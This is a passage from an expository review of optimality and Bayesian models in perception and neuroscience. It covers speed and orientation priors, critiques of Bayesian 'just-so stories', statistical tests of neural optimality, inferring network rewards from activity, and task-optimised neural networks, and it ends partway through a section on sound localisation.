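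Weiss and colleagues compared the model with six published sets of results and with a rhombus experiment of their own. For each experiment, they adjusted one parameter by hand, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, but this gave them limited freedom to fit the results. In the rhombus experiment, they could vary the parameter a hundredfold without changing the direction of the predictions, and no value would have made the model predict that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. The model predicted exact values less well. It gave the wrong curve for how perceived speed depends on contrast, and fitted better once they added a function that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast.

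They also acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review of research on such priors, explains that this evidence is hard to get because the speeds that reach the retina depend on how the eyes, head and body move as well as on what is in the scene.

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, found a different explanation for the illusions. They trained an artificial neural network to judge the motion of photographs moving at eight equally common speeds. Although this training did not favour slow speeds, the network also judged low-contrast patterns as slower. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so brightness within a small window varies less when the image moves slowly. Low contrast is therefore evidence of slow motion. When they reversed this relation in the training images,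 the network judged low-contrast patterns as faster.

Rideaux and Welchman then tested eight people. If a general prior for slow speeds causes the illusion, anything that makes speed harder to judge should make motion look slower. Varying a pattern's speed from moment to moment made judgements less reliable than lowering its contrast did, but only lowering the contrast significantly reduced the perceived speed. With so few observers, the experiment could have missed a small effect of varying the speed, but the difference between the two conditions was significant. They think that Bayesian models of motion may have the right form but be wrong about which fact of the environment people have learned, even though the models predict illusions well.

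### Recovering a prior and comparing it with the environment

Orientation is easier to study than speed because photographs show how often edges of each orientation occur. *Learning what to expect* describes an experiment in which researchers recovered people's priors for orientation from their judgements and compared them with the frequencies of orientations in photographs.

The experiment had to separate the prior from the noise. Five observers compared the average tilt of two groups of small striped patches. The patches in a group either all had the same orientation or varied, with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. Comparing two groups of the same kind shows how precise people's judgements are but cannot show a bias, which would shift both groups equally. Comparing a uniform group with a variable one revealed that people saw the variable group as closer to the nearest vertical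 or horizontal, by as much as 12 degrees.

For an ideal observer, the bias at an orientation *θ* is roughly

bias ≈ (variance of the measurement) × (slope of log *p*(*θ*)).

Researchers can work out the slope of the log prior from the bias and variance at each orientation, and then use the slope to work out the prior's shape. All five observers' priors peaked at vertical and horizontal. So did the distribution of orientations in photographs of natural scenes, and the peaks were about equally high.

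The researchers then replaced the model's fitted prior with the distribution from the photographs. This left nothing to adjust, yet the model predicted the observers' pooled judgements even better than it had with a prior fitted to those judgements. With a flat prior, it did not predict the bias towards vertical and horizontal. The bias was close to zero for diagonals, as the formula predicts where the prior is flat, even though observers' judgements of the uniform groups were least precise there.

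Anderson and Schooler used headline counts to test the theory of forgetting. These counts also measured a prior, the probability that someone will need an item now. Unlike the orientation experiment, the counts did not show what prior any particular person uses.

### When people fall short of the ideal observer

A gap between real and ideal performance shows that the observer has lost information or has not used it in a way that suits the stated task. The nervous system could add noise, the observer's prior could be wrong, or the observer could care about different errors from the ones the experimenter counts. Researchers can find out where performance drops by adding known limits to the ideal observer one at a time, such as the optics of the eye and then the noise in its receptors.

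How the gap between actual and ideal performance changes across conditions is often more useful than its size. In the apple example, someone who always reports the scale's reading has an average squared error of 100 with the best scale, 400 with the middle one and 1,600 with the worst. The ideal observer's errors are 80, 200 and 320. The person ignores the orchard's average, yet would look almost ideal with the best scale and very poor with the worst. Testing with the best scale alone could not show whether the person uses that average as a prior.

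When behaviour matches the best possible performance, the observer's method must preserve nearly all the useful information, but many methods could do that. Simoncelli points out that if the prior, the noise and the costs stay the same, the best rule is a fixed mapping from measurements to estimates, which a brain could learn from experience without representing any probabilities.

Some gaps may arise because good performance is expensive. Resource-rational analysis adds the cost of neural or mental effort to the cost of errors and asks which strategy makes the total smallest. Van den Berg and Ma (2018), in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, used it to explain why people remember each colour or orientation less precisely when they have to remember more of them. A common explanation is that memory has a fixed capacity, which people divide among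 the items. Van den Berg and Ma instead assumed that people choose how much to spend on each item by minimising

(probability that the item will be tested) × (expected cost of error) + *λ* × (precision),

where *λ* is the price of precision compared with errors.

As a simplified case, suppose that an item remembered with precision *J* has an expected loss from error of 1/(1 + *J*), that *λ* is 1/16, and that each of *N* items is equally likely to be tested. The best precision for each item is then 4/√*N* − 1, or zero if that is negative. This gives a precision of 3 for a single item, 1 for each of four items, 1/3 for each of nine, and 0 for each of sixteen. Total precision is therefore 3, 4, 3 and 0, so it rises and then falls as items are added, whereas with a fixed capacity it would stay the same.

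Van den Berg and Ma's full model accounted well for nine earlier experiments, and they found support for its prediction that the total resource devoted to memory can rise and then fall. The model also predicts that the probability of an item being tested matters, rather than the number of items as such. Experimenters control that probability, and in three of the nine experiments it differed between items. But van den Berg and Ma had to estimate *λ* and the shape of the penalty for errors from the same memory data they were explaining, and nobody had measured how much of the brain's resources a unit of precision uses.

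### Can almost any behaviour be called optimal?

This freedom is the main objection to the whole approach. Suppose that an observer has to say whether a faint signal is present. The measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 without the signal and 2 with it. The ideal observer says "present" above the threshold where

*p*(*m*|present)/*p*(*m*|absent) = [*P*(absent)/*P*(present)] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss].

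The left side is e<sup>2*m* − 2</sup>, which is about 3 if someone's threshold is 1.55. That threshold is best if the signal is absent three times as often as it is present and both errors are equally bad. It is also best if presence and absence are equally likely and a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. Any other threshold would be best for some other combination of how often the signal is present and how bad each error is.

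If a theorist is free to choose the prior, finding one that makes a behaviour optimal shows little more than that no alternative would do better in every state of the world. This follows from the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Given the possible states, the measurements and the loss function, a decision rule is called admissible if no other rule has an expected loss that is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Under certain conditions, for example when the numbers of states and responses are finite, every admissible rule minimises the expected loss for some prior.

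The theorem does not make every behaviour optimal. Someone who says "present" for weak measurements and "absent" for strong ones does worse than necessary whether or not the signal is there, and no prior with both states possible makes this behaviour optimal. But the theorem assumes a fixed cost function. If a theorist can also choose the costs, even this observer is optimal under a cost function that rewards wrong answers.

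No psychologist would propose that cost function, but Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that some real explanations come close. Goalkeepers stop the most penalty kicks when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump before the kick. An earlier paper had explained this by proposing that conceding a goal feels worse to goalkeepers if they stood still, and that they also want to avoid that feeling. Bowers and Davis found this reasonable, but objected that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too, using a cost function that counted only goals.

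Bowers and Davis made a similar complaint about the prior for slow speeds. In some experiments, fast patterns look faster at low contrast, not slower, although researchers disagree about whether this effect is real. Stocker and Simoncelli had inferred people's speed priors from how much their judgements varied in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (2006). They remarked that if their data had shown faster perceived motion at low contrast and high speed, a prior that rises at high speeds could have fitted it. Bowers and Davis argued that a theory whose prior can be changed to fit either result has not explained the one that occurred. They also objected that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler rules of thumb, which would often predict the same behaviour.

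The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love published a related critique in 2011 that distinguished "Bayesian fundamentalism" from "Bayesian enlightenment". Bowers and Davis compare the fundamentalist position to the view that psychology should study only the computational level and ignore how the mind carries out its computations. Jones and Love also complained that many Bayesian models only restate existing theories of mechanism. A later critique, *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, uses case studies to argue that researchers' choices of which tasks to report and which models to fit undermine the case for Bayesian models.

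Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood the aim of Bayesian modelling, which is to use optimal solutions to explain why people behave as they do. Not even the most committed Bayesian modellers believe that people are simply optimal. A particular model with a stated prior can fail a test, but the general framework cannot, just as no test can refute the general idea that thought arises from networks of simple units. Scientists judge such frameworks by whether they lead to successful new predictions. Griffiths and colleagues add that other kinds of models have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to state theirs openly.

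They agree that anyone who does claim that people are optimal needs strong limits on the assumptions. They cite the example of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's work on everyday predictions, which took its priors from measured distributions rather than from people's answers.

People often choose each option about as often as it pays off, a habit called probability matching. If one option pays off 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, matching succeeds 58 percent of the time, while always choosing the better option succeeds 70 percent of the time. Griffiths and colleagues describe an account in which people consider only one or a few samples of what might happen, because considering more takes effort. The assumption about effort does more than make matching count as optimal, because it also leads to a new prediction. When a correct choice is worth more, people should consider more samples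 and choose the better option more consistently.

Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that, in practice, researchers still take the success of a Bayesian model as evidence of optimality. They have a point even if the aim is only to explain a behaviour as a good solution to a problem, without claiming that people are optimal. Researchers must still show that people face that problem, so the prior and the loss function need independent support.

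### What measuring the prior leaves open

The orientation experiment supplied such support for the prior. The distribution of orientations in the photographs might not have matched the observers' behaviour, and nobody could then have adjusted it to fit. This answers the objection that theorists invent their priors, at least in this case.

The choice of photographs still matters, because the observers' priors matched natural scenes better than human-made or mixed ones. The general shape of the orientation distribution depends less on this choice. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports that vertical and horizontal orientations are more common than diagonal ones in both natural and human-made scenes. According to *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, vertical and horizontal orientations also dominate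 what infants see from their own viewpoint as early as three weeks of age.

Theorists must also choose the likelihood. Researchers have found biases both towards and away from vertical and horizontal, and a Bayesian model with the same prior can produce both. If neurons measure common orientations more precisely, as efficient coding predicts, the likelihood becomes lopsided and can push an estimate away from the prior's peak. Simoncelli describes a similar puzzle. After people look at a tilted pattern for a while, later patterns appear tilted away from it, whereas raising the prior probability of that tilt should make them appear closer to it. Stocker and Simoncelli proposed that exposure changes the likelihood instead. That may be right, but it shows that a theorist who has fixed one part of the model may still be free to adjust another.

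Costs are the hardest to determine. Even if researchers know that the faint signal is present half the time, a threshold of 1.55 is optimal for someone who minds false alarms three times as much as misses, and every other threshold is optimal for some other ratio. Changing the costs gives a better test. If an experimenter doubles the cost of a miss, the right side of the equation falls from 3 to 1.5 and the best threshold falls from 1.55 to about 1.20, whichever combination of prior and costs explained the original threshold. A threshold that stayed at 1.55 would contradict the model, provided that the change in payment changed how much the person minded misses. Simoncelli notes that experimenters don't know whether people adopt the costs set in an experiment, or how long people take to learn them.

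## How can a claim about a system's function be tested against recordings?

Evolutionary biologists faced an earlier version of the complaint that theorists can adjust a prior or a cost until any behaviour looks optimal. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused many biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits, inventing a purpose for each, and usually proposing another purpose when evidence ruled out the first.

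The title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each spandrel contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents a biblical river. Anyone who puts a dome on round arches gets spandrels, and the artists used them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the figures. Gould and Lewontin argued that many biological traits are by-products of this kind. For example, even if sexual selection favoured blushing in humans, that would not explain why blood is red.

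A claim about what a behaviour is for can be adjusted to fit contrary evidence, as two experiments on bluebirds show. D. P. Barash placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away. He did this three times, ten days apart, starting before the females laid eggs. The returning males were aggressive towards the model and their mates the first time, but much less so later. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the stuffed bird, and that Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first time after laying. When another group tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The group explained this as an adaptation too, suggesting that replacement mates might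 be scarce in this species, so an aggressive male would risk being left without one.

Gould and Lewontin considered selection the most important mechanism of evolution, but they wanted a test that could reject a proposed purpose. They retell a case where a simple observation was enough to reject one. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints, that the ridges on our fingers protect the delicate sweat gland openings between them, and Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges.

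### Comparing a neuron with random alternatives

Few claims about neurons are as easy to check. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, devised a statistical test that a proposed function can fail. The theorist first has to express the function as a utility *U*(*θ*), a number for how well the system would perform with the parameters *θ*. For a single neuron, the parameters might be the position and steepness of its response curve. Młynarski and colleagues then define a prior over the parameters:

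*P*(*θ*|*β*) = exp[*βU*(*θ*)]/*Z*(*β*),

where *Z*(*β*) makes the probabilities add up to one. If *β* is zero, all possible parameters are equally likely. As *β* increases, the probability concentrates on parameters with high utility, and in the limit only the best remain. For any given average utility, this is the most random distribution possible, so it adds no other assumptions about what the parameters should be.

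Suppose a neuron has 100 possible settings, four with a utility of 1 and the rest with a utility of 0. The probability that the neuron has one of the four good settings is 4 percent for *β* = 0, 46 percent for *β* = 3 and 86 percent for *β* = 5.

The null hypothesis is that *β* = 0, which means that the parameters are a random draw from everything physically possible. A likelihood ratio test compares this with the best-fitting positive value of *β*, using the statistic

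*Λ* = 2 log[max<sub>*β*>0</sub> *P*(*D*|*β*)/*P*(*D*|*β* = 0)].

Here *D* is the recorded data, and *P*(*D*|*β*) is the probability of the data averaged over all parameters, each weighted by its prior probability. To see how large *Λ* can become by chance, researchers draw random parameters, simulate recordings from them, calculate *Λ* and repeat this many times. If the *Λ* from the recorded data is larger than 95 percent of the simulated ones, they reject the null hypothesis.

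In the example, suppose the recordings show that the neuron has one of the good settings. The probability of that setting is 1/100 if *β* = 0 and approaches 1/4 for large *β*, so *Λ* is 2 log 25, or about 6.4. A random neuron would do as well only 4 percent of the time, so this neuron passes the test. When recordings are precise enough, the test always reduces to calculating what share of random alternatives would perform as well.

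The result therefore depends on which alternatives count as possible. If physiologists found that no real neuron could have 50 of the poor settings, 8 percent of the remaining settings would be good, and the same neuron would fail the test. Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of parameters and their range matters.

A neuron that passes is "optimised" in the sense that it performs unusually well compared with what it could have been. It may still fall short of the optimum, because evolution may not have gone that far or the true function may differ slightly from the proposed one. A significant result can also be unimportant, since enough data makes even a tiny advantage over chance detectable. Młynarski and colleagues therefore also estimate *β* and convert it to a normalised utility, which is 0 for the average of random parameters and 1 for the best possible ones. In the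 example, *β* = 3 corresponds to a normalised utility of 0.43.

### One neuron with four best settings

To show what can go wrong, Młynarski and colleagues simulated a neuron that fires with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) when the stimulus is *x*. The neuron fires half the time at *x*<sub>0</sub>, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. If *k* is negative, the neuron fires more often at low values. The stimuli form three equally common clusters around −2, 0 and 2, which might signal a predator, prey and a mate. The utility is the mutual information between the neuron's response and the cluster.

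The neuron can only fire or stay silent, so it conveys the most information, about 0.92 bits, by separating one cluster from the other two. It can do this equally well in four ways, all with the steepest possible curve.

| Direction of the curve | Position, *x*<sub>0</sub> | Clusters that make the neuron fire |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (*k* > 0) | Between low and middle | Middle and high |
| Rising (*k* > 0) | Between middle and high | High |
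| Falling (*k* < 0) | Between low and middle | Low |
| Falling (*k* < 0) | Between middle and high | Low and middle |

Knowing that this neuron maximises information is not enough to predict whether it fires for a high stimulus. A few recorded responses would show whether it does, but finding the nearest optimum is much harder in a system with hundreds of parameters.

A theory's optimum can also be physically impossible. The steeper the model neuron's curve, the more information it conveys, so the optimal curve is infinitely steep, which would require a neuron without noise. Młynarski and colleagues instead estimate the steepness from the recordings and test only whether the curve's position is good for that steepness. If the curve is shallow, the best position is at zero, in the middle of the central cluster. If it is steep, the best positions are in the gaps between clusters. Two neurons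 whose curves have very different positions can therefore both have a normalised utility above 0.9.

Sometimes the utility contains an unknown number. If spikes use energy, for example, the utility might be the information minus *ξ* times the average firing rate, where *ξ* is unknown. A small positive *ξ* makes firing for one cluster better than firing for two, which leaves two equally good settings instead of four. Given recordings from many neurons that share the same *ξ*, researchers can estimate *ξ* and *β* together. Theorists have often adjusted such numbers by hand until the prediction looked right. Estimating them jointly still leaves room to adjust them, but it shows how uncertain the result is.

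The test can easily miss an optimised neuron when data are scarce. With 20 responses from each of three simulated neurons that differed in utility, only the neuron with the highest utility passed. The method also distinguished optimisation from mere similarity between neurons. When Młynarski and colleagues simulated 64 neurons whose parameters clustered tightly in a region without high utility, the estimate of *β* was zero.

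### Monkeys, rats and worms

Młynarski and colleagues then applied the method to three sets of real data. For the primary visual cortex, they tested Olshausen and Field's sparse coding hypothesis. They compared 250 receptive fields from macaques with a million random ones, which they made by combining patterns common in natural images and confining each combination to a small area. Of the 250 neurons, 204 responded more sparsely than 95 percent of the random alternatives, whereas chance would have produced about 13. The population's normalised utility was 0.69, so the neurons were optimised for sparseness but not at the optimum.

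The neurons behind that average differ widely. A statistical model sorted them into a group of 135 with a normalised utility of 0.94, a group of 95 with 0.52 and a group of 20 with about zero. Młynarski and colleagues suggest that the poorly scoring neurons may be under other constraints or serve another function. They also note that a population can be sparse as a whole even if some of its members are not. Either could be true, but both replace a failed explanation with a new one of the same kind, a practice Gould and Lewontin criticised. Testing the whole population could show whether the second suggestion is right, but Młynarski and colleagues left that for later work.

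Młynarski and colleagues tested two possible functions against data on how 117 ganglion cells in the rat retina respond to the recent history of brightness. The first was predictive coding, in which the cells signal the difference between the current brightness and the brightness expected from the recent past. The cells had a normalised utility of 0.85 for this function, given the time span over which each cell responds, and 0.74 compared with the best filter of any time span. The second was tracking the current brightness as faithfully as possible. For that function, the estimate of *β* was negative, so the cells did worse than random ones. The method can therefore reject a function, although these two are easy to tell apart because a cell that responds mainly to changes is a poor gauge of steady brightness.

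The last example concerns the positions of neurons in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. If evolution has saved wiring, each neuron should be close to the muscles or sensory organs to which it connects. For a neuron at position *x* with *n*<sub>*j*</sub> connections to a muscle at *m*<sub>*j*</sub>, the assumed cost is

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n*<sub>*j*</sub>|*x* − *m*<sub>*j*</sub>|<sup>*ξ*</sup>.

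The normalised utility was above 0.9 for the 126 neurons connected to muscles and for the 86 connected to sensory organs. The theory does not specify *ξ*, so the researchers estimated it from the same positions. They obtained 1.6 for muscles and 1.9 for sensory organs, compared with about 0.5 for connections between neurons. Doubling the length of a connection would triple its cost if it leads to a muscle, but raise it by only 41 percent if it leads to another neuron. Młynarski and colleagues think that connections between neurons may matter more for the layout of the body. Direct measurements of the cost of connections would make this explanation more convincing.

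The worm data also show how a by-product could pass the test. The calculation takes the connections as given and measures how well the neuron's position suits them. But if a growing neuron tends to connect to nearby muscles, its position would suit its connections even if selection had never favoured short wiring. To separate these explanations, researchers would need evidence about development, for example from moving a neuron before it forms connections. Gould and Lewontin made the general point that a good fit between an organism and its environment is not enough to infer selection, and measuring the fit more carefully with a formal test does not show how it arose.

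The test also does not protect against a theorist who keeps trying new functions. If a neuron's parameters are random, each unrelated function has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of twenty will pass is 64 percent. Młynarski and colleagues warn that the more flexible the utility is, the easier it is to claim optimality. They limited themselves to utilities that had fewer adjustable numbers than there were parameters to predict.

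### Inferring a function from neural activity

Researchers often have no good candidate function to test. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, instead inferred the function from recorded activity. They adapted inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a system's actions to infer the reward it pursues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers specify a reward and a program learns which actions earn the most of it. If the program is moving through a maze, an observer who sees only its route may be able to work out where the reward is, and can then predict a new route after someone moves the walls.

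Chalk and colleagues treat every neuron in a network as if it were such a program. Its possible actions are firing and staying silent, and its surroundings are the other neurons and any external input. All the neurons share a reward *r*(*σ*, *x*), which depends on the input *x* and on the pattern *σ* of firing and silent neurons. The reward is not a chemical signal or anything the network receives. It is a mathematical description of which patterns are useful for the network's function. The theory assumes that the network maximises

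average of *r*(*σ*, *x*) − *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*(*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>; *σ*<sub>/*i*</sub>, *x*),

where *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the state of neuron *i* and *σ*<sub>/*i*</sub> is the state of all the others. The mutual information *I* measures how much a neuron's response depends on the rest of the network and the input, and *λ* is the price of that dependence.

This information cost also makes it possible to infer the reward from behaviour. Without it, any behaviour would be optimal under a reward that was the same for every pattern, so the observed behaviour could not rule that reward out. The cost means that a neuron should depend on its surroundings only as much as the reward justifies, so the strength of the dependence indicates how much reward the neuron can gain or lose.

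For a network without external input, Chalk and colleagues derived the reward directly from how often each pattern occurs:

*r*(*σ*) = *a* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log[*p*(*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>|*σ*<sub>/*i*</sub>)/*p*(*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>)] + constant.

The positive number *a* sets the reward's scale, which recordings cannot determine and does not affect the predictions. Each term compares the probability of a neuron's state given the states of the other neurons with its overall probability. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 80 percent of the time. With *a* = 1 and the constant set to zero, the inferred reward is 2 log(0.8/0.5), or 0.94, when they match and 2 log(0.2/0.5), or −1.83, when they don't. The formula implies that the network's function is to keep the two neurons in the same state. If the neurons were independent, every pattern would have the same reward.

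In this example, the formula would give matching a high reward even if the neurons matched only because of how the tissue grew, with no benefit to the animal. The formula assumes that the network is optimal and finds a reward that would make it so. As with the priors that can justify almost any decision rule, finding such a reward is weak evidence that the network has the corresponding function.

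### Predicting what happens after a change

Better evidence comes from using the inferred reward to predict how the network will respond under new conditions. Chalk and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated network of eight neurons whose input had two possible values. The reward was 1 if exactly two neurons fired for one value or exactly six fired for the other, and 0 otherwise. After they optimised the network, the number of active neurons was usually close to the target for that input.

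This function is hard to guess from the activity. Each neuron's probability of firing depends on the input and on how many others are firing, but nothing distinguishes two and six in these curves. Chalk and colleagues inferred the reward from the activity alone. Because the network received an input, they could not use the simple formula and instead searched numerically for the reward that made the observed responses most likely. They let the reward take any value for each of the 512 combinations of input and firing pattern. With enough data, the inferred values formed two groups, and the higher group contained exactly the combinations with the right number of active neurons.

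They then tested the inferred reward under new conditions. In one test, they made one of two equally common input values three times as common as the other. In another, they removed one of the eight neurons, so the remaining seven had to produce the same counts. Each time, they used the inferred reward to calculate how the neurons should respond, and compared these predictions with the responses of a network optimised for the true reward under the same conditions. The predictions became more accurate as they used more data to infer the reward.

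In a real brain, nobody knows the true reward, so such predictions are the only way to check the result. A larger simulation shows why a good fit to the original activity is not enough. Chalk and colleagues arranged 12 neurons in a ring and rewarded patterns in which exactly four neighbouring neurons were active. For a network of this size, they used an approximate method that needs extra assumptions about the reward, and they tried three. The first assumed that only a few patterns are rewarded, the second that reward depends on pairs of neurons, and the third that it depends only on how many neurons are active. All three inferred rewards matched the true one reasonably well for the patterns the network produced. But when the researchers increased the penalty on information, the reward based only on the number of active neurons failed to predict the new responses, while the other two succeeded.

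The same approach can identify what a sensory network encodes. In another simulation, seven neurons received an image of seven pixels and had to convey whether more than three were on. The neurons' responses changed gradually with the number of active pixels and did not reveal the cutoff, but the inferred reward did, because the only feature of the image that affected it was whether more than three pixels were on. If a network encodes a feature as efficiently as possible, the reward should also be proportional to the logarithm of the feature's probability given the neurons' activity. Researchers can therefore test whether a network codes efficiently without knowing beforehand which feature it encodes.

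All of this assumes that the network adapts to perform the same function after the change. A brain that has just lost a neuron may keep its old responses or adapt only partially, and then the prediction will fail even if the inferred reward is correct. Chalk and colleagues suggest checking whether the responses at least move in the direction that would improve performance. They also assume that the original network is exactly optimal, whereas Młynarski and colleagues allow for approximate optimality but need to know the function. Any penalty that the model omits, such as one for the energy used by spikes, becomes part of the inferred reward, so a low reward could mean that a pattern is useless or just that it uses a lot of energy. The number of possible patterns also doubles with every neuron and exceeds 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred neurons, so large recordings always require assumptions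 about the form of the reward, like those that gave different answers for the ring.

### Inferring an animal's beliefs and goals

An animal's behaviour can be a better starting point than its neurons, because natural selection acts more directly on behaviour. But an animal may act on mistaken beliefs. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes inverse rational control, a method that infers both an animal's goals and its internal model of the task. The method assumes that the animal chooses the best actions according to its own model, even if that model is wrong.

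Suppose an animal repeatedly opens a box that refills with food at random times, and opens it as soon as the expected gain exceeds the effort. If the animal believes the box has a 10 percent chance of refilling each second, and the effort of opening it equals half the food's value, it will wait seven seconds. An animal that believes the chance is 5 percent, and for which the effort equals 30 percent of the food's value, will also wait seven seconds. But if an experimenter doubles the effort, the first animal will never open the box and the second will wait 18 seconds. Experimenters therefore need to observe behaviour in situations varied enough to separate beliefs from goals.

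The method works in two stages:

1. Calculate the best behaviour for many combinations of beliefs and rewards, and find the combination that makes the animal's recorded actions most likely given what it observed.
2. Calculate what an animal with that internal model would believe at each moment, and look for neural activity that represents those beliefs and changes as they do.

The second stage tests whether neural activity reflects the inferred beliefs, since a model might predict every action correctly even if nothing in the brain corresponds to its beliefs. If the beliefs are present, the activity should also change over time according to the model's rule for updating them. In the box example, the signal should rise while the animal waits and fall to zero when it finds the box empty.

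Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that foraged suboptimally. It recovered the agents' internal models and rewards, and how their simulated neural activity represented and updated beliefs. Pitkow, who developed the method with Wu, describes a similar demonstration with an artificial neural network trained to forage. These results show that the inference can succeed when its assumptions hold. With a real animal, researchers cannot check the result against a known internal model, and the beliefs and rewards they consider may not include the right ones.

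A related method tries to recover the algorithm as well. Raju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Inference*, assume that the brain represents hidden causes in its surroundings as points in a graph and estimates them by passing messages along the graph's connections. They also assume that every connection uses the same basic rule. They recovered the hidden variables, the connections between them and the rule from the activity of a simulated brain built this way. Even with enough data, some ambiguity remains, because certain changes to the connections and the rule cancel each other out. The assumption of a shared rule makes the problem solvable, so a good fit would support the algorithm only if models without a shared rule fitted less well.

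### Systems without a known objective

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, object that researchers do not know the objective of the vast majority of natural systems that seem to compute. Even an animal's fundamental goal is often unclear. Experimenters can choose a task for an animal and study how its brain solves it, but they then assume that the brain works optimally on that task. That assumption is easier to defend for finding food than for pressing a button when a pattern on a screen changes.

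The inverse methods address part of this objection, because they don't require knowing the objective beforehand. But they still assume that there is one, and they would return a reward even for a system never selected or trained for anything. A successful prediction about new conditions makes it more plausible that the system has a real function. For many natural systems, though, it isn't clear what would count as adapting to perform the same function.

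Wolpert and Korbel also point out that the same physical system can perform different computations depending on how an observer translates its states into symbols. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if it stands for 0. They discuss limiting how complicated the translation can be, so that it does not do the computing itself, but these two translations are equally simple.

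Chalk and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by defining reward in terms of spikes, which need no translation, though this also limits what they can infer. In their simulation, the method shows that the network should fire two spikes for one input and six for the other, but not why those numbers would be useful. To learn that in an animal, researchers would have to study the cells that receive the spikes and what the animal does as a result.

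## What do networks trained on natural tasks show about why brains work as they do?

Chalk and colleagues inferred a network's function from its activity. Researchers can also start with a task that an animal faces in its natural surroundings, train an artificial neural network to perform it, and check whether the network resembles the animal. They call such a network task-optimised. They never train it on brain recordings or people's judgements, so fitting to those data cannot explain any resemblance. Rideaux and Welchman's motion network is an example.

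Training networks on natural tasks extends the ideal observer to problems too complicated for a formula. A formula can give the best estimate of an apple's weight, but nobody can write one for the direction of a barking dog in a furnished room, because it would need the probability of every combination of sounds, echoes and noise. A network can learn a good solution from examples. That solution is probably not the best possible one, since the network can stop improving too early in training, and another kind of network may suit the problem better.

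Experimenters can vary four things:

- The *objective* is what training rewards. For example, *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* describes a network trained to predict what it will see next. It captured the responses of neurons in visual cortex better than networks with other objectives.
- The *training data* can come from natural or deliberately unnatural surroundings.
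- The *architecture* includes the network's layers and connections, and any simulated sense organs. In *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, researchers trained some networks on signals from a simulated normal ear and others on signals from a simulated implant.
- The *learning rule* determines how the network changes with experience. Most of these networks learn from exact labels, which animals rarely get. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* replaces the labels with rough feedback from a small built-in circuit. One version of this circuit can do little more than tell left from right.

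### Object recognition and the visual cortex

The founding result concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' IT cortex. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, in many positions, sizes and poses, on unrelated backgrounds.

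The researchers then tested thousands of small networks on the same images. They measured how well each network's outputs distinguished the eight object categories and predicted the neural recordings. To predict the responses at each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs on some of the images and tested it on the others. They used the recordings in this comparison but not to train the networks.

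Networks that recognised objects better tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those the researchers optimised for recognition. The best optimised networks predicted the responses as well as networks selected specifically to predict them.

Yamins and colleagues next built a larger network, choosing its design by how well it recognised a different set of objects. It matched the accuracy of the IT recordings on the original categories. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance (the variance not due to noise) in IT responses, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted responses in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input, although its training used no information about V4.

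The researchers tested whether being able to tell objects apart, such as a chair from a face, is enough to predict these neurons' responses. A hypothetical observer that knew every image's category predicted the responses better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, so the network's layered architecture must have contributed to its accuracy too.

This result made it plausible that the need to recognise objects shaped IT cortex. But a different objective might have had the same effect, since networks trained without category labels later predicted IT responses well too. We can't tell from a single good match which parts of the training produced it.

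### Hearing in altered worlds

If two loudspeakers in different places each play a click, one very slightly after the other, people hear a single click coming from the loudspeaker that played first. Researchers call this the precedence effect and have long suspected that it is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive later than the original sound and from misleading directions. Gould and Lewontin warned against accepting this kind of explanation just because it is plausible. Testing it directly would require listeners whose ancestors evolved in a world without echoes.

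Francl and McDermott (2022), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, created such listeners artificially. They placed recordings of natural sounds in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise, and calculated what would reach each ear of a standard mannequin. They trained networks to identify the direction of each sound. On recordings from a real conference room, the networks were about as accurate as people. The networks also sometimes confused front and back, as people do when they cannot move their heads.

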